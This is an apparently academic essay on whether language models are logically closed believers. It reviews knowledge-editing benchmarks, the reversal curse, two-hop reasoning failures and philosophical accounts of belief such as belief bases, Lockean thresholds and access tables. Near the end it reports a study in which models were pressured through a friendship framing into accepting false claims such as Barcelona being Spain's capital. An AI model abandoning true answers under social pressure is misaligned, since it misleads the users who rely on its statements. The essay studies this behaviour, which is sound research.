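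A question counted as correct if the model correctly answered at least one of its three wordings, so the scores overstate how reliably an edited model gives the right conclusion. Later work, including *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), uses the same rule.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of consequences. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, then Carminowe's siblings should include Prince, which is a reversal. The professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's, which takes two hops. Prince's mother should stay the same. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit.

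Methods that change the weights averaged between 38% and 66% across six kinds of test, including easy ones such as whether the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson". A much simpler method, which leaves the weights alone and begins the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, did better. With a LLaMA model of 7 billion weights, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. On logical consequences of edits to popular entities, such as the reversal about siblings, it scored 57.2% and ROME scored 22.0%.

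When ROME failed, the models kept the old answer only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise they responded that the answer was unknown or gave one that was wrong both before and after the edit. So a failed edit often damages the old beliefs without putting the right new ones in their place.

These 2023 tests used models that are very weak by current standards, but later work followed the same pattern. For example, Akyürek and colleagues tested Deductive Closure Training on MQuAKE. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly after different numbers of edits.

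| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo, which keeps edits in an external memory | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Training on direct implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Training on implications drawn with related facts | 41.7 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Training on both kinds | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

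With ten edits, asking the model to recall related facts before drawing implications doubled its score, though the scores are rough because each run had only 30 questions. The gain makes sense, because the related facts supply the second premise that a two-hop conclusion needs. The advantage shrank as edits accumulated, and after 1,000 edits even the best method answered fewer than one question in six correctly.

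MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced with MQuAKE, instead derives consequences when a question is asked. The model splits the question into single-hop questions, answers each one, and checks the answer against a list of edits before going on. Changing a fact therefore requires only one new entry in the list. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a recent system of this general kind could answer multi-hop questions about edited facts without retraining.

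### Where the new fact comes in the chain

Some recent results for fine-tuning look far better. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-32B about fictional officials and executives. For each new fact, a language model wrote a background story, and Qwen wrote multi-hop questions that used the fact as a step. One copy of Qwen answered the questions with the story in its prompt, and another learned to give the same answers without it.

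The trained copy correctly answered 93.8% of the test's multi-hop questions without written reasoning. But ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts alone reached 86.5%. The difference was larger on questions that joined two or three new facts, where the trained copy scored 71.9% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 36.5%.

Ordinary fine-tuning does well here and badly elsewhere, probably because multi-hop tests mix two kinds of question, as *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) suggests. In the first kind, the new fact supplies the bridge entity, and the model already knows the answer. For example, a model learns that a woman is now a citizen of Japan and is asked who the head of state of her country is. In the second kind, the new fact supplies the answer. If the model instead learns that Japan has a new head of state, the answer to the same question is the name it has just been trained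 on. In Shi's main test set from MQuAKE, 241 of 300 questions were of the second kind, and three models with 7 or 8 billion weights answered 81–89% of them correctly after plain fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues' questions are probably mostly of the second kind too, because a model knows no other facts about a fictional official that could supply the next hop.

After plain fine-tuning, each of the three models correctly answered about 30% of the 213 questions where the new fact supplied the bridge, although they could state the new facts 97–100% of the time. They had correctly answered 51–54% of the corresponding questions about the original facts.

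The high scores on questions that end with the new fact probably don't contradict the result from Zhang and colleagues, whose symbolic network could use an isolated fact as a first hop but not as a second. Shi trained on each new fact for 40 rounds, and the models began to give the new answer where it didn't belong. After training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 42% of the questions it used to get right about the same relation for other people or places. A model that answers "Japan" too often will be right whenever the answer is Japan, whether or not it has combined the facts.

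AlphaEdit, a more precise editing method, gives a fairer comparison because it leaves 93–99% of other facts intact. With AlphaEdit, the models answered 46–53% of the questions where the new fact supplied the bridge, but only 2–12% of those where they first had to work out the subject of the new fact. Ordinary language models therefore show the same pattern as the symbolic network.

Shi's results also cast doubt on whether training on consequences makes a model infer. CaKE, a method that adds practice questions written by another language model, scored 27–34% on the 213 questions, no better than plain fine-tuning. It helped only on questions whose answers already appeared in its training text. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' method scored 34–38%. These methods seem mostly to add the particular consequences stated in the training text. However, Shi's models were smaller than Gao and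 colleagues', and the adapted version left out the stories.

### Storing a fact in a usable form

Shi traces the failures to the form in which fine-tuning stores the new fact. After plain fine-tuning, a model's internal state at the end of "the country she is a citizen of" was no closer to its state for Japan than before. To test whether this mattered, Shi replaced that state with the one the original model has when it reads the word "Japan". When Qwen2.5-7B models had to complete a sentence, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% for every ordinary method, so the second lookup could often work once it received the right input. Balesni and colleagues had suspected a mismatch of this kind between outputs and inputs.

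Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce the right state itself. Let h be the model's state at the end of the description, and e the original model's state after reading "This is about Japan". LEGIBLE adds

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

to the training loss, which is zero when the description and the name produce the same state. A further term keeps the states for a few other people where they were. The training data contains no multi-hop questions.

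With LEGIBLE, the three models answered 62–71% of the 213 questions immediately, more than they did with their original knowledge. On the questions that Balesni and colleagues built from invented and real facts, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. Even when the question named the bridge entity, the model could answer only 67%.

This differs from both routes, because the model stores one fact and can then derive several consequences without writing anything. But the three models lost between 34% and 54% of what they had known about the same relation for other subjects, and plain fine-tuning made them lose more. Shi also gave most edits their own set of added weights and never put more than about 20 facts into one set, so it isn't clear how well the method would work with thousands of edits. LEGIBLE doesn't help with reversal, since the model can still get from the woman to Japan but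 not from Japan to the woman.

### How far each route reaches

These methods differ from real closure because they don't satisfy the Iteration condition, Cn(B) = Cn(Cn(B)). If C₁(B) is a set of beliefs B together with everything that follows from it in one step, applying C₁ again usually adds more, because every new conclusion can serve as a premise. Deductive Closure Training approximates C₁(B), since Akyürek and colleagues applied it to a single layer of implications. They could repeat it, but each round would require storing more and would build on any mistakes from the previous round.

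Written reasoning can go further, as long as the model has room to write and keeps recalling the facts it needs. Stored consequences can shorten the chain: a model that has stored the right two-hop conclusions, and recalls them as well as single facts, can answer a ten-hop question in five lookups. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time, this raises accuracy from about 60% to 77%. But the developer then has to find and replace those conclusions whenever one of their premises changes, whereas a model that derives everything only needs the new premise.

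Neither route helps with a fact the model can't recall. The model can't derive consequences from a premise it doesn't retrieve, whether it is reasoning in writing about a question or writing its own training data. The developer can put the missing fact in the prompt, but only if she knows which one is missing.

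## Accounts of belief that do not require closure

GPT-4o usually failed the two-hop questions in SOCRATES when it had to answer immediately, but got most of them right when it could write out its reasoning. It had the same weights both times, so it's hard to describe what it believes with a single list of sentences. A list closed under logical consequence doesn't explain why the model usually failed when answering immediately, while a list of only what it can say at once doesn't explain why it succeeded with written reasoning.

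People also fail to combine things they know, and philosophers and logicians have proposed several accounts of belief that do not require closure. To be useful here, an account must allow a believer to miss two-hop conclusions and reversed facts, but still rule out enough to make predictions. It should also predict what happens when the model is allowed to reason in writing.

### Explicit and implicit belief

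*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes explicit from implicit belief and requires only implicit belief to be closed under logical consequence. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if she actively holds it to be true, and implicitly believes it if it follows from what she explicitly believes.

In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) gives simple, exact definitions of explicit and implicit belief. Each agent has a belief base, a set of sentences with no closure condition. She explicitly believes α if and only if α is in her base. She implicitly believes whatever is true in every state of affairs that fits the common ground (the information that all the agents commonly believe) and in which every sentence in her base is true. For example, if her base contains p but not q, and the common ground includes p → q, she believes p explicitly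 and q only implicitly.

Belief bases can describe both failures. If we put the two facts about Lennon in a model's base and the rules for identity in the common ground, the model implicitly but not explicitly believes that Ono is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Similarly, a base can contain "Tereshkova is the first woman in space" without the reversed sentence.

Unfortunately, belief bases can describe almost anything else too. A base can contain "p and q" without p. Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that, for any finite set of sentences, there is a formal structure in which an agent knows exactly those sentences. The theorem covers accounts that list what an agent knows, as well as three others that logicians have used to avoid omniscience. It depends on allowing agents who consider no world possible. Without that allowance, some of these accounts rule out contradictory knowledge,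 but they still permit gaps. So it means little that a belief base fits the reversal curse, because it would have fitted the opposite result just as well.

Levesque's own logic is more restrictive. He replaced possible worlds with situations, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation she considers compatible with how things are. She can believe both p and "not p, or q" without believing q, because p may be both true and false in some of those situations. But if she believes "p or q", she also believes "q or p", because the two are true in the same situations.

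This account fits the compositionality gap better than the reversal curse. Its logic is propositional, so it treats "a = b" and "b = a" as unrelated atoms and allows someone to believe one without the other. But anyone who extended it to identity would probably treat reversing a sentence like reordering one, which would rule out the reversal curse.

The account also describes a missed two-hop question strangely. The model would miss the conclusion because it takes seriously a situation in which Lennon both did and didn't perform "Imagine". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a similar complaint about models of belief that use impossible worlds. He asks whether, when he overlooks that his chess move allows an easy checkmate, he gives some probability to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, and what that situation would be like. He finds no plausible answer and concludes that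 his problem is "one of access, not ignorance".

### Awareness and algorithms

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1988 that an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world she considers possible and she is also aware of it. Halpern and Pucella explain the intuition that she must be aware of a concept before she can know anything that involves it.

The formal definition lets the agent be aware of any set of sentences, so she can be aware of "a = b" and unaware of "b = a". The intuition behind the definition rules this out, because both sentences involve the same concepts. Kubyshkina and Petrolo make this intuition precise. In their logic, each basic sentence has a topic, and the topic of a complex sentence combines the topics of its parts. Words like "not" and "and" add nothing to the topic. An agent who has one of two equivalent sentences can lack the other only if she doesn't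 grasp its topic.

If we extend this to names and descriptions, "a = b" and "b = a" have the same topic and are true in the same worlds, so anyone who believes one must believe the other. The same problem arises for the two-hop question. The conclusion that Ono is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is only about things that the two premises mention, so an agent who grasps both premises grasps the conclusion, and it is true in every world where they are. Awareness therefore describes neither failure if it means having the concepts, and it has the same weakness as a belief base if it can be any set of sentences.

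Halpern and Pucella also review algorithmic knowledge. On this account, an agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and she knows the sentence if it returns "Yes". Experimenters test language models in much the same way. The account also handles chain of thought easily, since a model that writes out steps is running a longer algorithm.

The algorithm takes a whole sentence as input, and "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" already contains her name. Llama 3 8B could usually pick her name from four options but almost never produced it when it wasn't supplied, so a "Yes" for the sentence wouldn't show whether the model can name the film's director. To describe the reversal curse, an account has to record which part of the sentence the question supplies.

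### Belief as high probability

Closure also fails if believing something just means being confident enough of it. The Lockean thesis, named by the philosopher Richard Foley, is that it is rational to believe a sentence if its probability reaches some threshold λ. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, require λ to be above 1/2, so that nobody believes both a sentence and its negation.

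Let A be the claim that Lennon performed "Imagine" and C the claim that Ono is Lennon's spouse. Suppose that a believer gives each a probability of 0.9 and that her threshold is 0.85. The probability that at least one of them is false is at most 0.1 + 0.1, so

P(A ∧ C) ≥ 1 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8.

If A and C are independent, the probability of A ∧ C is 0.81. The two-hop conclusion follows from A ∧ C, so it is at least as probable, but it may be no more probable. She can therefore believe both premises and not the conclusion, even though her probabilities are coherent. As more premises at 0.9 are added, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls to 0.5 for five premises and zero for ten.

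This isn't a rare exception. Flaminio and colleagues show that a threshold believer's beliefs are closed only if she is almost certain of a great deal. If they are closed, there is one strongest belief that implies all the others. If that belief leaves open n complete descriptions of how things might be, its probability must exceed n/(n + 1). Ten unsettled, independent yes-or-no questions leave open 1,024 descriptions, so she would have to be more than 99.9% sure of her strongest belief.

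However, the threshold gives the believer a good reason to say "I'm not sure", but not to give a wrong name. In the example, her probability that Ono is the spouse is at least 0.8, so her probability for anyone else is at most 0.2. If asked for a name, she should say Ono. The same is true whenever both premises have a probability above 0.75, because the conclusion is then more likely than not.

The experiments on the compositionality gap mostly count how often a model gives the wrong name. If we treat a model's probabilities for its answers as degrees of confidence, the Llama and Qwen models that Balesni and colleagues trained on synthetic facts did not resemble the believer in the example. They knew both premises but gave the right conclusion no more probability than a wrong one, which no choice of threshold would make coherent. The excuse has more force when a model is unsure of the single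 facts. If it gives each of two premises a probability of 0.6, coherence requires only that it give the conclusion at least 0.2, so a wrong answer could be more probable than the right one.

The threshold account of belief doesn't allow for a failed reversal. As Flaminio and colleagues point out, if φ implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ. A threshold believer therefore believes everything that follows from any one of her beliefs, and closure can fail only for conclusions that depend on several beliefs together. "Tereshkova is the first woman in space" and its reverse imply each other, so they are equally probable, and a threshold believer believes either both or neither.

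One could drop the requirement that equivalent sentences always have equal probabilities, and there are good reasons to do so for a limited reasoner. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, the laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she hasn't calculated it.

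"Logical Induction" proposes a weaker standard of the same name. It treats a reasoner's probability for a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and these prices can change from day to day. The reasoner meets the standard if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

Such a reasoner might at first price "b = a" at 30 cents and "a = b" at 90 cents. A trader could then buy a share of the first and sell a share of the second. Both shares pay the same in the end, so the trader is guaranteed a profit of 60 cents. To avoid losing money this way on pair after pair of sentences, the reasoner has to learn to price each sentence and its reverse the same.

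Logical induction thus allows failures of reversal early on but requires the reasoner to overcome them eventually. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models scored close to 0% on new reversals after ordinary training, even when they had seen thousands of facts stated in both directions. This doesn't strictly conflict with the standard, which sets no deadline, but it suggests that ordinary next-word training doesn't pressure a model the way the traders pressure the reasoner. Training doesn't penalize a model for giving a low probability to a reversed sentence that never appears in its training text.

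### Fragments of belief

In the 1980s, David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested that a person may have several bodies of belief instead of one. Elga and Rayo (2019) adapt an example of Lewis's in *Fragmentation and information access*. Andy acts as though Charing Cross Road runs east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, but as though it runs north to south when he goes by train. He relies on a coherent picture of the area each time, but uses a different one for each kind of trip.

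Suppose that each fragment of a believer's mind is logically closed. One fragment may contain the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine" and another the fact that his spouse is Ono. If no fragment contains both facts, none has to contain the conclusion that the performer of "Imagine" is married to Ono. This account is a good description of a model that answers a question about each fact correctly but misses the two-hop question that combines them.

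Fragmentation alone doesn't describe a failed reversal. Stalnaker represents the content of a belief by the possible worlds in which it is true, and "a = b" and "b = a" are true in the same worlds. Any fragment that contains one therefore contains the other, however many fragments the mind is divided into.

Elga and Rayo add the missing conditions under which a believer can use her information. Their example is the reverse phone book, which contains the same information as an ordinary one but sorts the entries by number. Computer hackers in the early 1980s prized these books because they could look up whose number they were about to call. With an ordinary book, they would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find the name.

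Human memory can work like this too. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but he can't come up with her name when someone asks who lives there.

Does Jack believe that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden? If we say yes, we will expect him to answer both questions, and if we say no, we will expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an access table, which lists the information available to him under each condition. For the version of GPT-4 that Berglund and colleagues tested in 2023, the table would be:

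| Condition | Information available to the model |
|---|---|
| Asked who Tom Cruise's mother is | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother |
| Asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is | Nothing relevant |

The information in the upper row would be enough to answer both questions, given the ordinary link between mothers and sons. Because the table pairs information with a question, it can describe the failure even if a fact and its reverse have the same content.

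One might instead say that Jack has only a memory of his neighbour's name, and that it becomes a belief when he recalls it. Elga and Rayo reply that we would still need a table of which questions lead him to recall which memories. The same reply applies to the suggestion that a language model has no beliefs until someone asks it something.

### What the model believes, according to the table

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) reject the view that believing something means having it in some row of the table. Their example is the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "mt", which stumps many people who know how to spell "dreamt". In the row for solving the puzzle, a stumped person gives a low probability to the claim that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling, and therefore a high probability to its negation. If one row were enough for belief, she would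 believe both the claim and its negation. Requiring the information in every row would be just as bad, because it would imply that she doesn't know how to spell "dreamt".

The puzzle also resembles the multiple-choice results with the invented celebrities. The puzzler can't find the word from its ending, but if someone asks whether "dreamt" ends in "mt", she says yes at once. Barrington's name among the options probably helps Llama 3 8B in the same way.

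Elga and Rayo instead suggest, as a rough guide, that we credit someone with a belief if her access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. On this view, there may be no definite answer to whether GPT-4 believed that Cruise is Pfeiffer's son. It would name Pfeiffer when asked who Cruise's mother is, but it wouldn't name Cruise when asked who Pfeiffer's son is. The table is more useful for predicting GPT-4's answers than a yes or no about whether it had the belief.

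A more serious worry is that access tables may be no better than belief bases, since a table with enough rows can fit any behaviour. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that with very specific conditions, the table would merely list what someone does. They ask for rows broad enough to describe a person's behaviour systematically but detailed enough to capture most of it.

The reversal curse does well by this standard, because two broad conditions cover most open questions about facts that a model has learned in only one order. The information is available if the question supplies the part that came first in the training text, and unavailable if it supplies the part that came second. This rule can also be used to predict results for facts that nobody has tested.

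The compositionality gap is harder to put into a short access table than the reversal curse. A model's success on a two-hop question can depend on whether a country or a year links the two facts, and even on whether filler follows the question. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, that a model can use a fact as the second hop if it used the fact that way during training. But they established this in small networks trained on symbols. Until someone confirms the rule in large models, an access table will predict failed reversals better than failures on two-hop questions.

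The table also doesn't explain the failures. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave open which features of a mind make information available for one purpose but not another. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation, the view that the information is divided into separate states, from the view that access depends on how the thinker processes its representations.

Both ideas seem to apply to language models. Back-patching corrected up to two-thirds of the missed two-hop questions in one model without giving it any new information, which suggests that much of the problem there is in how the model processes what it has already stored. For reversal, the training methods that work seem to store each direction separately. A model without such training is like an ordinary phone book, which contains the fact but is nearly useless for finding a name from a number.

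### What each account predicts for written reasoning

Chain of thought is a good test of these accounts because it does not change the model's weights. The table summarises what each account allows and predicts.

| Account | Missed two-hop conclusion | Failed reversal | Effect of chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief base | Allowed | Allowed | Can turn any implicit belief into an explicit one |
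| Awareness of concepts | Ruled out | Ruled out | None |
| Belief above a threshold | Allowed, but the right answer stays the most probable if both premises are above 0.75 | Ruled out | None |
| Closed fragments | Allowed | Ruled out | Helps if it brings two fragments together |
| Access table | Allowed | Allowed | Helps if a written step is a cue for the next fact |

The threshold account doesn't explain well why GPT-4o answered correctly much more often after writing down an intermediate answer such as "John Lennon". Writing it down doesn't change how well supported the two premises are, so a coherent believer should be about as likely to answer correctly before writing it as after.

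Belief bases correctly allow for improvement, but they don't predict where it will occur. The reversed fact and the two-hop conclusion are both implicit beliefs. If anything, the reversed fact should be easier to make explicit, because it follows from one premise instead of two.

If an access table describes what a model believes, written reasoning should help much more with compositional questions than with reversed ones. Once the model has written the intermediate answer "John Lennon", it only has to recall Lennon's spouse, and it can access that information when given his name. A reversed question has no such intermediate step, so written reasoning should help little unless the model can list the possible answers and check each one.

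Elga and Rayo have their own model of reasoning, in which each step makes more information available. In their example, Professor Moriarty offers Watson a bet on a complicated sentence about whether it is sunny (S) and windy (W):

((S ∧ ¬W) ∨ S) ∧ (¬(W ∧ S) ∧ ((S ∧ W) ∨ W)).

The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. Watson can't see at a glance that the sentence is a contradiction, so he works through it in pieces. The left half is true exactly when S is. The right half requires W to be true, but also rules out W and S together. After combining these results, he declines the bet.

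This is a good description of how a written step can help a language model, with two differences. First, at each step Watson learns how "and", "or" and "not" apply to the sentences he is considering, whereas a model that misses a two-hop question usually has trouble retrieving a fact. Second, in Elga and Rayo's simplified model, what Watson learns is added to every row of his table, so he never has to work it out again. A language model's weights don't change while it writes, so in a new conversation without the earlier text, it has the same access table as before.

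### Should a limited believer do better?

This leaves open whether a model that misses a consequence is doing anything wrong. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman follows his complaint about junk beliefs with a rule that someone should add a belief only if she has an interest in whether it is true.

Under Harman's rule against mental clutter, a model need not store the answer to every possible two-hop question in advance. But a direct question gives it a reason to work out the answer, so the rule doesn't justify getting it wrong.

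Christopher Cherniak's theory of minimal rationality sets a low standard for having beliefs. An agent must make some of the sound inferences from its beliefs that would be appropriate to its aims, but not necessarily all of them. A model that combines facts about countries but not facts about years can meet this standard. So can one that never reverses a newly learned fact, as long as it makes enough inferences of other kinds. But a believer that meets this standard can still deserve criticism for a particular mistake.

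Cherniak's work on memory provides a better excuse for failing to draw a conclusion. As Elga and Rayo describe it, a creature with a large memory can't search all of it whenever it has to act. It needs a small short-term store and fast, incomplete searches, which turn up different things in different circumstances. So a person can miss an obvious conclusion without being unreasonable if one of the premises didn't come to mind in time.

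A model that has to answer a two-hop question immediately is in a similar position, because it has a fixed number of layers and can't decide to keep searching. But the model no longer has this excuse when it is allowed to write. In Elga and Rayo's theory, an agent can choose to stop and think, and should do so if the likely benefit outweighs the drawbacks. If writing a sentence that names Lennon would make a model far more likely to name the right spouse, the model should usually write it. If a developer has forbidden written reasoning, the developer is responsible for that choice.

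A reversal failure can be excusable even after the model has had a chance to write out its reasoning. A person stuck on the "mt" puzzle may think for several minutes without remembering "dreamt", and we wouldn't call her irrational. If writing doesn't help a model find Barrington's name either, we can't fault it for failing to write more. Its failure is then a defect of memory, though a much more severe one than most people have.

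It would be natural to set a stricter standard, on which a believer may miss distant consequences but never an obvious one. Elga and Rayo show why this doesn't work for someone with a single set of probabilities. Take a chain of sentences A₁, …, Aₙ in which each obviously implies the next. If she respects every step, then

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ),

and so P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), however long the chain is. Long proofs consist of obvious steps, so the stricter standard would also require her to respect implications that nobody could see without the proof.

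They avoid this by requiring a competent believer to recognise obvious connections only between the sentences she is currently attending to. She can meet this requirement at every step of a long proof without knowing its conclusion before she starts.

Neither failure shows that a model falls short of this standard by overlooking an obvious connection between sentences it is considering. When a model has to answer the "Imagine" question from its weights, the sentence "Lennon performed 'Imagine'" isn't in its context. The original sentence about Barrington is also missing from the context when someone asks who directed her film.

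The results with facts in the prompt come closer to testing that. GPT-3 did well at reversing such facts, but most of the small models that Allen-Zhu trained did little or no better than guessing when they had to join two facts in the prompt. If having a sentence in a short prompt counts as attending to it, those models failed to meet even a standard designed for limited believers.

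## The argument from the two failures to the denial of closure

The case against treating language models as closed believers rests on five premises:

1. A model that reliably answers a question correctly believes the answer.
2. A closed believer who believes the premises of a valid inference also believes its conclusion.
3. Models reliably answer questions about the premises and still get the conclusion wrong.
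4. They get it wrong because they don't believe it, not because of how someone asked.
5. The failures persist as models grow.

Therefore capable models are not closed believers, and growth will not turn them into closed believers.

The argument treats a correct answer about Lennon's marriage as a sign that the model believes Ono is his spouse, and a wrong answer to the joined question as a sign that the model lacks the belief that would answer it. The second inference is riskier, because a model can give a wrong name for many reasons but can hardly name an obscure person's spouse correctly without having the information somewhere.

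A closed believer believes the conclusion by definition, as long as closure covers beliefs taken together and the logic includes identity. The failures are also well documented, at least for models that have to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues found that models that recalled both facts almost perfectly did no better than chance on questions that joined them, and Berglund and colleagues found that models answered almost no reversed questions correctly. The disagreement is about what counts as belief, what a wrong answer shows, and what to expect of later models.

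### Do correct answers show belief?

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use the example of a dictionary to show that a system can carry information without believing it. People learn from a dictionary without supposing that it knows anything.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief also has to aim at truth. Someone who believes she is a head chef is mistaken if she isn't one, but someone who only imagines it is not. Pre-training instead gives a model's internal states the aim of helping to predict the next token of the training text. Representing the world accurately might help with this, but a false representation would also serve that aim if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that models that have only been pre-trained generally have no beliefs. Fine-tuning can change this if it rewards truthful answers,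 for example through human ratings.

If they are right, some of the best-known evidence for the reversal curse isn't about believers, because Berglund and colleagues used base versions of GPT-3, which had gone through only pre-training. The objection is weaker for the chat models in which Lin and colleagues found the same failure, since developers had also trained some of them, such as the Llama 2 chat models, on human ratings.

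No one seems to have published a direct reply to Hofweber and colleagues. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject some critics' similar argument that a model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. They argue that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth in the process. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

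Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the model's states are beliefs, because truth would only be a means to prediction. But that denial matters little for forecasting a model's answers, because a state that tracks the truth and guides what the model writes has the same effect on its answers whatever the state's purpose.

A more radical objection is that the model's answers mean nothing. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that what an expression means on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions. If so, a model's answer "John Lennon" might not be a claim about Lennon. But this wouldn't rule out internal states that work like beliefs. A forecaster can also still check whether the model produces the name that a believer would give.

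### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein don't think that answers alone are good evidence of stable beliefs. They would look inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and judge it by four standards:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, and rewording a sentence doesn't change the verdict.
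- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it writes, so altering the state changes the answers accordingly.

A state can meet each standard more or less fully, and meeting only one can be misleading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a method for reading beliefs from a model's internal states. It was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The method had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

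The coherence standard applies directly to reversal. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model should have the same belief about "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". If a model treats the two differently, its state is less belief-like, and with enough failures of this kind, it is no longer useful to speak of belief.

The argument against closure faces a problem if believing something partly consists in drawing its obvious consequences, because a failure to draw them is then also evidence that the model never fully believed the premise. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses a test of this kind, checking whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. A model that says what Daphne Barrington directed but can't say who directed her film would pass only part of the test. If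 that meant the model had no beliefs, it still wouldn't be a closed believer, but its failure wouldn't be a case of a believer failing to draw a conclusion.

The same study also casts doubt on the reliability of correct answers. Sokol and colleagues tried to talk 16 models out of five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, without offering any evidence against them. In some conversations they established that the user and the model were friends and that friends must trust each other, and the model then accepted that Barcelona was the capital. Some February 2026 models resisted longer than their October 2025 predecessors, but the researchers still found conversations that overturned the claims. They don't report how often such pressure works, so it is hard to say how fragile the answers are in ordinary use.

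These models did draw a conclusion, but from premises they should have rejected. When new premises conflict with an old belief, closure doesn't determine which to give up. A forecaster who assumes closure also has to assume that the model will still believe the premises she checked at the start of the conversation.

### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict its answers to other questions. They used 500 cases in each of three subjects: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions about one uncertain claim. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient, sometimes with stated costs or betting odds.

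They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief in the claim. To predict decisions under new instructions, they used the formula

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). Here τ is the probability above which the instructions make acting worthwhile, and the researchers estimate α and β from other answers. Suppose that α = 0, β = 3 and z = 0.6, and that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes τ = 1/3. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5, and 1/3 corresponds to odds of 0.5. The odds that the model acts are therefore (1.5/0.5)³ = 27 to 1, or about 96%.

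A single number, z, predicted the answers of the most capable models well. When the researchers inferred z from a model's probability answers and used it to predict decisions, or the other way round, they usually put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate for kinds of instruction and subjects that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

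Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that the models of the time could not represent probabilistic beliefs coherently. Models have improved since, but the tests also differ. Smolin and Wilder allow for noise in every answer, so a model can do well on their test even if its stated probabilities don't exactly obey the laws of probability.

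Their results are good evidence that the most capable models have something like beliefs, but the results show less about closure. Each prompt contained the patient's details, the game so far or a description of the experiment, so the models didn't have to combine facts stored in their weights. The questions also stated the claim, whereas a reversed question requires the model to supply the missing name.

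### Do norms of coherence apply?

Hofweber and colleagues call something arational, rather than irrational, if the norms of rationality don't apply to it. A toaster, which has no beliefs, is an example. They consider merely pre-trained models arational but argue that coherence norms do apply to models trained to be truthful, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

Their logical norm forbids contradictions, which is less than closure requires. A model can answer "I don't know" to the "Imagine" question without violating the norm. If it gives a wrong name, it contradicts itself, because it can't be true that Lennon performed the song, that his spouse is Ono, and that the performer's spouse is someone else.

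They also argue that a truthful model's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. This norm applies to failed reversals because equivalent sentences have equal probability. The argument for the norm uses the Brier score as its measure of inaccuracy. This score is the sum of (t − c)² over a set of sentences, where c is the degree of belief in a sentence and t is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

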